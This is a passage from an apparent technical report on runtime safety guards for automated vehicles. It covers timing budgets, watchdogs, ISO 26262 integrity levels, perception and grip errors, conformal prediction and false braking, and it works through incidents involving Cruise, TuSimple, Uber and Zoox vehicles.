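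There is a strong case that a car should not decide by itself to move again after a collision. The Cruise car waited about a twentieth of a second between stopping and pulling over. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has established where every pedestrian is, including anyone who may be underneath it. Remote staff make mistakes too, and Cruise first recorded this crash as minor based on what its remote team reported. But if the car stays still, there is time to correct a mistake, as emergency crews did in San Francisco when they reached the remote team through the car and asked them to keep it where it was.

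## Enforcing limits in real time

In the San Francisco crash, the Cruise car took 0.16 s to turn its prediction of an impact into steering and braking commands. It travelled about 1.3 m in that time, and the brakes still had to respond. With every guard, the car travels some distance before the guard can affect its motion, because the guard's measurements are already old when it uses them and its commands take time to work.

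### Adding up the delays

At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels 3 m during each 100 ms of delay. The table lists invented but plausible delays for a case where an obstacle suddenly comes into view.

| Stage | Usual delay | Worst case | Distance in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 40 ms | 70 ms | 2.1 m |
| Perception | 60 ms | 100 ms | 3.0 m |
| Planning | 80 ms | 150 ms | 4.5 m |
| Guard | 5 ms | 20 ms | 0.6 m |
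| Message transfer | 5 ms | 20 ms | 0.6 m |
| Brakes begin to act | 150 ms | 200 ms | 6.0 m |
| Total | 340 ms | 560 ms | 16.8 m |

The two columns differ partly because programs run in cycles. If a planner starts a new cycle every 100 ms, a detection that arrives just after the start waits almost 100 ms before the planner reads it. Engineers who time each program separately and add up the results will miss these waits.

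The total corresponds to the response time ρ in the RSS formula, which was 0.5 s in the earlier examples. If the real delay is 0.56 s, a guard still set to 0.5 s makes the safe distance to the stationary lorry 2.8 m too short. The car travels about 1.9 m further before it brakes. The formula allows for the car accelerating at 2 m/s² until it brakes, so the car is also going slightly faster and needs another 0.9 m to stop. Braking at 4 m/s², it hits the lorry at about 4.7 m/s.

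A guard that skips some stages can respond sooner. Autoware's emergency brake uses raw distance measurements, so it doesn't wait for perception or planning. With the figures in the table, this would cut the worst case to 310 ms and save 7.5 m. However, a brake that doesn't identify objects is more likely to react to harmless ones.

No single time limit suits every car. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US regulator NHTSA, requires the controller to calculate a steering correction, and the steering to carry it out, within set times. It leaves both times "TBD", which is reasonable for a generic design. For a particular car, engineers can derive the limits from the hazard. In the earlier example of a sudden 3 m/s² steering fault, the correction had to begin within about 0.5 s to keep the car in its lane,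 so detecting the fault, switching and moving the steering must together take no longer than that.

### When the calculation is late

A guard's *deadline* is usually when the next command is due. To be sure of meeting it, engineers need to know the guard's *worst-case execution time*, the longest it can take on its processor with any permitted input. They can find this for a guard that compares a few numbers with limits by analysing the longest path through the code. A guard that searches for a plan is much harder to analyse, because the number of steps depends on the scene and other programs may compete for the same processor and memory.

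Research papers often report only average computing times. The policy-library guard by Kim and colleagues took a mean of 5.9 ms per step in the ice test, well within the controller's 50 ms update interval, but the mean doesn't show how long the slowest step took. If one step in 10,000 took more than 50 ms (an invented rate), the guard would miss a deadline about every eight minutes. The late steps would probably cluster in crowded scenes, where the guard matters most.

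If an optimiser misses its deadline, the guard still has to send a command. Sending the learned driver's command unchecked would leave the limits unenforced. Repeating the last command may be tolerable for one cycle but quickly becomes dangerous in a bend. The optimiser's unfinished solution is usable only if it already satisfies every limit, and many optimisers produce solutions that break some limits until they are nearly done.

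A better design has a safe plan ready before the search starts, such as the stored fail-safe trajectory of Pek and colleagues. The guard then uses the rest of the cycle to search for a safe plan closer to the learned driver's proposal. If the search hasn't finished in time, a timer sends the stored plan. The timer must be independent of the search, because a program stuck in a loop can't signal that it is late. Kim and colleagues include a "contingency control" for steps where no policy produces a permitted command, but the guard still needs the timer in case the search doesn't finish.

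### Between two checks

The proof for the braking barrier function assumes that the guard adjusts the command continuously. A real guard checks the car's state, sends a command and leaves it unchanged until the next check.

Suppose the guard runs every 0.1 s with α at 20 per second, and a car at 15 m/s has 0.75 m to spare. With 6 m/s² of braking available, the guard's limit on acceleration is

6 × (20 × 0.75/15 − 1) = 0,

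so the car may hold its speed. A continuous guard would start to demand braking almost immediately. This one waits 0.1 s while the car travels 1.5 m, which turns the 0.75 m to spare into a shortfall of 0.75 m. Even with full braking from then on, the car hits the obstacle at 3 m/s.

If the command is exactly at the limit, the spare distance after an interval *T* is

*h*(1 − α*T*) − ½*aT*²(1 + *a*/*b*).

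When the car is braking or holding its speed, the second term can't reduce the spare distance, so the car stays safe as long as α*T* is no more than 1. In the example, α*T* is 2. All the values of α in the earlier table meet this condition at ten checks a second. Accelerating at 2 m/s² reduces the spare distance by about 1 cm more per step.

Brake delay requires a further margin. If the brakes take 0.2 s to respond and the guard has just missed a change, the car could accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.3 s before it starts to slow. It would travel 4.6 m in that time, and its stopping distance would grow by 1.5 m. Engineers can repair the proof by subtracting these 6.1 m from *h*, so that the guard commands full braking while the car still has that much room. Past a certain point, speeding up the brakes reduces the margin needed more than speeding up the guard does. Here, doubling the guard's speed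 would recover only about 1 m, whereas removing the brake delay would recover about 4 m.

### Why the last check often runs on its own chip

A large neural network needs a powerful computer, which usually runs many other programs too. openpilot's guard runs on a small microcontroller, one of two STM32 models, according to *Welcome to panda*. The guard's code is short enough for one person to read, and its timing is easier to predict because little else runs on the chip. The guard also keeps working if the main computer crashes, overheats or runs out of memory.

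According to *opendbc*, the panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing to the car until the main computer selects a set of safety rules. comma's release firmware also disables some developer modes, including SAFETY_ALLOUTPUT. If the chip restarts during a drive, it should therefore return to silent mode rather than pass on unchecked commands.

A separate chip doesn't remove every shared weakness, because both computers may still use the same power supply or the same faulty speed sensor. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) proposes separating them further by giving the safety controller its own sensors and a second network, so it can steer and brake the car when the main ones fail. The simplest backup uses no sensors and only stops the car. Fu and colleagues expect this design to cost less than the Boeing 777's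 flight control, which uses three full copies of the system and a vote between them, though they offer no cost data.

### Watchdogs, counters and timestamps

Becker and colleagues list 1,005 possible causes of unsafe behaviour in a lane-centring system. Only 29 are software errors, while 196 involve signals that go missing, arrive late or change on the way between the sensors, controller and actuators. The counts don't show how often each cause occurs, but they explain why so much of a guard's code deals with messages.

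A *watchdog* is a timer that a program must reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a reaction, such as switching off the motor. A *heartbeat* is a message sent at regular intervals that does the same job between computers. Such supervision is standard, and AUTOSAR's *Explanation of System Health Monitoring* (2021) describes it as part of both of the industry body's software platforms.

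Other checks apply to each message:

- A *counter* goes up by one each time, so the receiver can detect lost and repeated messages. A counter that returns to zero after 15 can't reveal the loss of exactly 16 messages.
- A *checksum* is a number calculated from the message's contents, and it reveals accidental changes. An 8-bit checksum misses about one randomly corrupted message in 256.
- A *timestamp* shows how old the contents are, provided that both computers agree on the time.

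If a program puts an old command into a new message, the counter and checksum will both be correct. A timestamp reveals the problem only if the software adds it when calculating the command, because a timestamp added when sending the message makes the old command look new.

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, 2022) divides the monitors for an automatic emergency brake into those that check data, the network and the control algorithm. Message checks cover only the first two, so a dangerous command that arrives intact and on time will pass them. The guard therefore still needs its limits on steering and braking.

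### E-Gas, a precedent from engine control

Once carmakers replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with electronics, a software fault could make a car accelerate on its own. A German industry working group agreed on a common monitoring design called E-Gas. *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) traces its use in drive-by-wire systems to the 1990s.

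Level 1 controls the engine. Level 2 monitors Level 1's inputs and outputs and intervenes if the result isn't permissible. Level 3 checks the processor that runs Level 1, using a separate monitoring chip. The chip sends the processor test questions and can shut off the engine's actuators if the answers are wrong. An ordinary watchdog would miss a processor that resets the timer on time but calculates incorrectly.

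*EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's account of the design, lists rules that would also suit a driving guard. The car must test its shutoff paths in every driving cycle, because otherwise a broken switch can go unnoticed until it is needed. The sender of a message is responsible for its contents, and the receiver checks the transmission path and whether the message is current.

In an automated car, the learned driver would be Level 1, the guard Level 2 and the chip that supervises the guard's processor Level 3. Texas Instruments (2023), which makes such processors, also considers E-Gas usable outside engine control if it suits the new application's timing and environment. In engine control, however, Level 2 can use the position of the accelerator pedal as a simple reference for how much power the driver wants, while a driverless car has no equally simple reference for where it should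 steer.

E-Gas also lets the system stop the engine when no other controllable reaction is available. A driver can still steer after the engine stops, but no one can take over if a driverless car shuts off its steering. *EGAS Architecture Concept* recommends the design for systems that need moderate integrity and suggests looking to aviation for systems that must keep working after a fault.

### Integrity levels in ISO 26262

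ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, sets how rigorously engineers must develop each part. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (E0 to E4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (C0 to C3). A table converts these ratings into an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or QM if ordinary quality management is enough.

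When all three ratings are 1 or above, adding them gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. Leaving the lane at motorway speed can kill (S3), motorway driving is common (E4), and an inattentive driver can't correct the fault in time (C3), so the hazard is ASIL D.

Using the first edition of the standard, Becker and colleagues rated these hazards for lane centring:

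| Hazard | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver, or Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Too much steering | D | D |
| Too little steering | B | D |
| Unexpected loss of the system | B | D |

The last row counts against comma's claim that doing nothing is always safe. Sudden loss of steering assistance needs more than ordinary quality management (QM) even with an attentive driver, and it is as serious as excessive steering with an inattentive one. For comparison, *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) lists unintended acceleration as ASIL B and loss of acceleration as only QM.

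The ASIL D rating for excessive steering assumes no limit on steering torque. A guard that limits the torque takes on the ASIL D requirement. Becker and colleagues also require the system to enter a safe state and warn the driver if the calculated torque exceeds its limit, which is closer to openpilot's blocking than to Autoware's clipping.

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between parts, and develop some of them to a lower safety level, if they can show that the parts are sufficiently independent. One permitted division assigns ASIL D to the guard and only QM to the function it checks. This is probably the most practical way to fit a learned driver into the standard, because the standard's development rules suit hand-written code much better than a large neural network. But a guard is not fully independent if it relies on the network's own object detections, as the guard of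 Patiño Idarraga and colleagues partly does.

*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) proposes running the safety path on two processor cores in *lock-step* to reach ASIL D. Both cores carry out the same instructions, and a difference between their results reveals a hardware fault. This comparison doesn't detect programming errors, because they produce the same wrong result on both cores.

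ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. If a network works as designed but mistakes worn paint for a bend, a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies instead. An ASIL D rating gives good assurance that a guard will meet its specification, but the specification may still be inadequate.

### Keeping control after a fault

Becker and colleagues distinguish *fail-safe* systems, which enter a safe state after a fault, from *fail-operational* systems, which keep working. Two controllers are enough to detect a fault, because their outputs will disagree. To keep working, the system must also identify which controller is wrong, so it needs either three controllers that vote or two that can each detect their own faults and drop out.

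The actuators need the same protection. If the car can steer only through its power-steering motor, a single electronic fault can leave all the controllers unable to turn the car. Becker and colleagues suggest braking the wheels on one side as a backup, since this also turns the car.

A fault in the actuator can also bypass the guard. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models*, a 2020 analysis of a power-steering unit based on a real Thyssenkrupp product, describes how wrong input data inside the unit can cause "uncontrolled self-steering". This steering doesn't come from a command the guard sent, so the guard cannot block it, and the steering unit must detect the fault itself.

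### How comma tests its guard

comma runs automated checks on changes to its safety code. According to *opendbc*, one tool looks for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that restricts error-prone uses of the C programming language, and the compiler treats warnings as errors. Tests cover the safety rules for each supported car variant, and together they must run every line of the safety code at least once. *Welcome to panda* adds tests on every current version of the hardware, including message forwarding on all buses and communication delay.

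comma also uses a *mutation test*, in which engineers deliberately introduce errors to see whether their checks detect them. In *opendbc*, this test applies to the coverage of the MISRA rules, not to the steering and speed limits. It would be valuable for the limits too, because full line coverage can miss a simple mistake. Suppose someone types a torque limit of 400 instead of 300. Tests that send 100 and 500 will run every line and pass. A mutation test that changed the limit would expose this weakness. So would tests exactly at the limit and just above it, like those comma uses for Ford cars.

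Coverage and mutation testing can miss a check that a programmer forgot to write, because there is no line to cover or alter. Code tests also can't establish that a limit is right for a particular car, so comma still needs injection testing on the road.

### A steering command two and a half minutes old

On 6 April 2022, an automated TuSimple truck veered left on a motorway in Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and a test engineer were aboard, and nobody was hurt. TuSimple told NHTSA in a report, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), that the two had tried to engage the driving system before its computer had been initialised. The company blamed human error.

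According to an internal company report cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the truck carried out a two-and-a-half-minute-old left-turn command that the system should have erased. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 4.4 km in that time.

Neither account describes TuSimple's message format, so some of these answers are conditional:

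| Check | Would it have stopped the command? |
|---|---|
| Checksum | No, if the old command was intact |
| Message counter | Only if the system resent the original message |
| Watchdog or heartbeat | Yes, if the truck required a healthy signal before engaging |
| Start-up check | Yes, if it confirmed that the computer was ready |
| Timestamp from when the software calculated the command | Yes |
| Rate limit | No, but the truck would have turned more gradually |
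| Steering limit based on speed | No, but the swerve would have been gentler |
| Comparison with the lane ahead | Yes, if the guard had a correct view of the lane |

Even with lateral acceleration limited to 2.5 m/s², the truck could have moved 4 m sideways in about 1.8 s. Such a limit mainly gives the safety driver more time to respond. The driver took over, and TuSimple reported only a scuffed tyre and a damaged radar unit. The Journal also reported that, before the crash became public, safety drivers had complained that turning the wheel did not always switch the system off.

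Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that blaming the accident entirely on human error was misleading, because common safeguards would have prevented it. Their argument is the stronger one, because someone will eventually skip a step in a start-up procedure, and the driving system should be unable to engage until every step is complete. TuSimple made that change after the crash. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration later cleared the company without penalties, according to TuSimple's account in The Truckers Report.

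A start-up check wouldn't help if the planner froze during a drive and the controller kept using the planner's last command, so the truck also needs an age limit on commands. The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggested that a truck shouldn't respond to commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old. That may be too strict for some systems. Autoware's controller, for example, sends a command every 0.03 s, so its latest command would often exceed that limit. A limit of 0.1 s would tolerate two lost messages in a row and would still have rejected the TuSimple command, which was about 150 s old.

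## Errors in perception and in the vehicle model

A guard can run on time, on a working processor, with every formula correct, and still let the car hit someone because its inputs are wrong. A guard that uses more inputs has more ways to fail like this.

### What each guard needs as input

| Guard | Inputs | What a wrong input does |
|---|---|---|
| Torque cap | The requested torque | Very little, since the cap is a fixed number |
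| Steering limit based on speed | Speed, and grip if the limit varies with the road surface | Allows too much steering, or too little for the bend |
| Distance guard | The car's speed, braking and delay, plus the position and speed of every relevant road user | Makes the car brake late, never, or for no reason |
| Predictive guard | All of these, plus the road's edges, a model of the car and limits on how others move | Accepts a plan that will fail, or rejects a good one |

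A car can often detect a faulty speed sensor, because the reading disappears or jumps to an impossible value. There is no such sign when the detector misses a road user, because the list of obstacles is empty whether the detector has failed or the road is clear.

### Perception errors in a distance guard

A simple guard might brake at 6 m/s² once an obstacle is within the car's stopping distance, which is 18.75 m at 15 m/s. If the perception system misses the obstacle, the guard never brakes, and the car hits the obstacle at 15 m/s unless the learned driver brakes.

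People very close to the car can be especially hard to track, as the Cruise crash showed. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

A wrong distance does more damage than its size suggests. If the guard reads every distance 10 per cent too long, it brakes when the obstacle is really 17 m away. The car is only 1.7 m short of the room it needs, but it hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. For a fractional error *e*, the impact speed is

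*v*√(1 − 1/(1 + *e*)),

so a 10 per cent error leaves 30 per cent of the original speed, and even a 1 per cent error leaves 10 per cent.

The software can also wrongly predict where another vehicle will go even when the detector measures that vehicle's position correctly. A Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas in April 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the car's behaviour, an error that could occur above 40 mph.

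Braking for a phantom object puts the traffic behind at risk. Suppose the detector reports a lorry that isn't there, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s. A driver following 15 m behind at the same speed takes 1.5 s to react, brakes equally hard and hits the car at a relative speed of 9 m/s. If the phantom disappears after 0.3 s and the guard releases the brakes, the car loses only 1.8 m/s and the driver behind has time to respond.

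A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van is not a detector fault, because no sensor on the car has a view of them. The guard has to limit speed before anyone appears. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, and a pedestrian needs a time τ to get from the edge of the van into the car's path. If the car is at least 0.3*v* + *v*²/12 away when the pedestrian appears, it can stop. If it is closer than *v*τ, its front will have passed before the pedestrian arrives. No dangerous distance remains between these two as long as

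*v* ≤ 12(τ − 0.3).

A car that passes 1.5 m from the van may travel at up to 5.4 m/s (19 km/h) if pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s. One more metre of clearance raises the limit to 11.4 m/s (41 km/h). If the pedestrian is a child running at 4 m/s, the limit at the wider clearance falls to 3.9 m/s (14 km/h), which most cities would find unacceptably slow beside every parked van.

Smoke can hide a hazard in the same way. In June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that heavy smoke had obscured, then braked hard while trying to steer away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that the vehicle reversed out under remote guidance.

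### Misjudged grip

A guard can measure the obstacle perfectly and still misjudge the road. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the guard waits until the obstacle is 18.75 m away, expecting 6 m/s² of braking. If the tyres can supply only 4 m/s², the car's speed at the obstacle is

√(15² − 2 × 4 × 18.75) = √75,

or about 8.7 m/s. The car needed 28.1 m to stop. In general, the impact speed is *v*√(1 − *b*ᵣ/*b*ₐ), where *b*ᵣ is the real braking and *b*ₐ the assumed braking. Losing a third of the braking leaves 58 per cent of the speed, whatever the speed was.

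A guard that starts braking gently tolerates some of this error. With α at 0.5, the barrier function starts braking 48.75 m from the obstacle and never commands more than about 3.5 m/s², so the car still stops with the 4 m/s² available. With α at 2, the guard first acts at 26.25 m, when even full braking can't prevent the collision. The gentler setting protects the car by accident, though, and fails if the tyres can supply only 2.5 m/s².

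Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe and Protected* that RSS and similar models assume fixed limits on what a car's brakes and steering can do. These limits can change, because cars contain protection software that restricts a component when it detects early signs of a fault. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate how long it will be before such a restriction begins and adjust the RSS parameters in advance. For two cars at 20 m/s, with the values used earlier, a drop in the follower's braking from 4 to 3 m/s² raises the safe gap from 40 m to 59 m. The follower needs to open that gap while its brakes still work normally. They tested the method in simulation. It depends on a warning from the protection software, so it can't prepare the car for black ice, which comes without warning.

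### Common-cause failure

Suppose a learned driver misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a guard misses one in 1,000 (invented figures). If the errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million encounters. If the guard relies on the learned driver's own detections, it misses everyone the learned driver misses, and the combined rate is one in 10,000, the same as with no guard.

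Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats two protections at once. It can happen even with separate detectors. If glare or darkness also blinds the guard in a tenth of the cases where the learned driver fails, both miss about one pedestrian in 100,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

A guard that uses the same detections as the driving network can still catch planning errors, such as a planned path through a pedestrian the network has detected, but developers can't rely on it to protect against missed objects. The neuro-symbolic guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues adds a radar channel for this reason.

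When a guard shares sensors with the driving system, the car must also be able to detect when those sensors become unreliable. In March 2026, the US regulator, NHTSA, upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) alleges that the system can fail to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and fail to warn the driver. A guard that used the same cameras and the same degradation check would also lose its view of the road without raising an alarm.

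### Separate sensors and checks that ignore object type

Cameras, radar and lidar fail in different conditions, so a guard with its own sensor shares fewer blind spots with the learned driver. Engineers then need a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose each of two independent sensors misses one object in 1,000 and reports a phantom every 1,000 km (these figures are also invented). If the car brakes when either sensor reports an object, it misses one in a million but brakes for a phantom every 500 km. If it brakes only when both agree, phantoms almost disappear, but it misses about one object in 500. A second sensor reduces both errors only if something else, such as the strength or persistence of each signal, helps to settle the disagreements.

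A *class-agnostic* check treats any solid object in the car's path as an obstacle, so it can respond to a fallen tree or an overturned trailer that a network has not learned to classify. Radar suits this check well because it measures distance and closing speed directly, but it also detects metal covers in the road and overhead signs, which can trigger false braking. It measures sideways movement poorly, so a radar-based check may not react to a crossing pedestrian until they are already in the lane.

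### Margins for measurement error

If a sensor's error has a known limit, the guard can assume the worst case within it. Suppose the braking barrier function has α = 0.5, and the measured distance may be wrong by 1 m and the measured speed by 0.3 m/s. If the measurements are 30 m and 15 m/s, the guard uses 29 m and 15.3 m/s. The spare distance falls from 11.25 m to 9.5 m, and the required braking rises from 3.75 to 4.1 m/s².

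This is a simple *robust barrier function*. Its condition holds for every state that the measurements allow, so the original proof still works as long as the errors stay within their assumed limits. However, the car brakes earlier, and the limits are hard to choose. A camera's distance error may usually be under 1 m but occasionally reach 10 m, and a guard that always allows for 10 m would be very hard to use in a city. No distance margin helps with an object that the detector has missed.

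### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* sets the margin from recorded errors. Engineers collect *n* cases in which they know both the measured and the true distance, and sort them by how much the sensor overestimated. To allow a miss rate *p*, they choose the error whose rank is (1 − *p*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and *p* at 5 per cent, this is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 m, the guard subtracts 1.2 m from every reading. The corrected distance in the next case then has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the true distance.

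The method requires no assumptions about how the detector works or how its errors are distributed, but the old cases and the new one must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Calibration on summer data therefore gives no guarantee for driving in snow.

Even when the condition holds, the coverage is an average. If 90 per cent of driving is in clear weather with 99 per cent coverage, and the rest is in fog with 60 per cent, the average is still just over 95 per cent. Very low miss rates also need a lot of data. A rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases.

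Successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore used a version that adjusts itself during the drive. Their guard has a neural network that estimates how safe the car will be after each proposed command. One step later, it compares this estimate with an updated one. It then changes its working miss rate *p*ₜ by the rule

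*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ + λ(*p* − *e*ₜ),

where *e*ₜ is 1 if the network overestimated safety by more than the current margin and 0 otherwise. A lower *p*ₜ produces a larger margin. When the estimated safety of a command, less the margin, falls below a threshold, a learned backup takes over.

One of the tests sets *p* to 0.2 and λ to 0.05, so each error lowers *p*ₜ by 0.04 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.01. The long-run share of errors approaches *p*, even without exchangeability. But if *p*ₜ starts at 0.2, the bound still allows errors in 37 of the first 100 steps. After a long run of good predictions *p*ₜ can reach about 1, and in the worst case it would then take around 25 consecutive errors to force a switch to the backup. At ten steps a second, a car could crash well before then. Huriot and colleagues' term for the result, a "soft safety guarantee", is a fair description.

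The guard was tested only in simulation. In one test, a car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, which took about 600 steps. Random disturbances to speed and steering made its behaviour differ from the training data. The car spent an average of 17.8 steps below the safety threshold with no guard, 3.4 with a fixed switching threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one. Without disturbances, the figures were 15.0, 1.2 and zero.

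A harder test used fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Guard | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, *p* = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, *p* = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, *p* = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive guard reduced unsafe steps by up to a factor of seven compared with the fixed guard, and used the backup only slightly more. But the car lost most of its progress with either guard, and the unsafe steps were those the network classified as unsafe, not collisions. The updated estimate that the guard uses to detect errors also comes largely from the same network. If the network misses an obstacle at two successive steps, the two estimates can agree and the guard may record no error. This is another case of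 common-cause failure, which conformal prediction doesn't remove.

### Why a rarely needed guard intervenes mostly in error

Making a guard more sensitive reduces missed interventions but increases false ones, so engineers can reduce both only by giving the guard better information.

Suppose one in a million of the learned driver's proposals is unsafe, and the guard catches 99 per cent of the unsafe ones but wrongly rejects one in 10,000 safe ones. Out of 10 million proposals, it stops about ten unsafe ones and about 1,000 safe ones. So about 99 per cent of its interventions are errors, even though it classifies 99.99 per cent of proposals correctly. At ten proposals a second, passengers would experience a false intervention about every 17 minutes.

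The guard may still be worth having. If half of the unsafe proposals would have caused a crash and one false intervention in 1,000 causes one, the guard prevents about five crashes and causes one. If the makers then improve the learned driver so that it produces a tenth as many unsafe proposals, the same guard prevents half a crash and still causes one. These figures are invented, but in general a guard needs a lower false-intervention rate as the learned driver improves, or it will eventually do more harm than good.

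The obvious way to reduce false interventions is to wait for confirmation, though waiting too long is dangerous. If a phantom usually lasts for one camera frame, a guard that requires three frames in a row will ignore most phantoms but delay its interventions by perhaps 0.2 s.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the software did.

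| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

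The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as one. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 s before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down, towards a phone that was streaming a television show, until about a second before impact. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking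 limits, so, as designed, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

In addition to the delay, Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and its jerk to 5 m/s³. The jerk limit makes ordinary driving smoother, but it meant that full braking took 1.4 s to build up. Based on the speeds that the NTSB lists, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when suppression began. Assuming a brake delay of 0.2 s, immediate braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed only to about 34 mph within both limits, compared with about 23 mph without the jerk limit.

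A correct prediction would have made more difference. At 2.6 s before impact the car was about 50 m from the pedestrian, and even within Uber's limits it could have stopped in about 46 m. A class-agnostic guard that braked for anything in the lane would also have made more difference. At 1.5 s before impact, when the pedestrian was partly in the lane and 28 m away, braking at 7 m/s² without a jerk limit would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², and braking that hard would have stopped it in time.

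The Volvo already had something close to such a guard, a factory emergency brake that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory brake avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but a British test on a closed course also found that the standard car avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

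The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It criticised the combination of this suppression with software that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and found that the lack of hard braking increased the risk of testing on public roads. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if that can only reduce the severity of the impact. The car could also have braked moderately while it checked the hazard. One second of braking at 3 m/s² gives useful extra time if the hazard is real and slows the car by only 3 m/s if the alarm is false.

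### Unexpected braking on the road

US records from NHTSA show that Uber's concern was reasonable. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler lorries that may brake for objects that aren't there. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) concerns Hyundais whose emergency brake can act earlier than drivers expect. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a long investigation of Teslas that slowed suddenly under cruise control or driver assistance, which are separate from their emergency brake.

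| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler lorries, 2017–22 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Investigation upgraded, October 2025 |
| Hyundai cars and pickups, 2025–26 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall, May 2026 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | None identified | Investigation closed, June 2026 |

Drivers are much more likely to report a crash than a brief jolt, so the table can't give the risk per false intervention. It does suggest that the consequences vary a lot. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, but a driverless car has no one to do that.

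Zoox, whose robotaxis have no driver, recalled 258 of its driving systems in March 2025 because they could brake hard unexpectedly, for example when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind (NHTSA, 2025). In a related investigation, NHTSA found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists, and three caused injuries.

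Better sensing may reduce the problem. Some of the Daimler lorries had a different make of emergency brake, and NHTSA found a significantly lower complaint rate for it on the same models. Some of Tesla's complaint data coincided with its mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone, though NHTSA did not conclude that the change was the cause. Neither record compares how often the systems failed to brake for real obstacles, so a brake with few complaints might be less sensitive.

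Hyundai described its camera software as "conservatively tuned", and its remedy was to retune the software to match drivers' expectations of when the car should brake. Hyundai, too, gave no figure for how much later the new version brakes when the obstacle is real.

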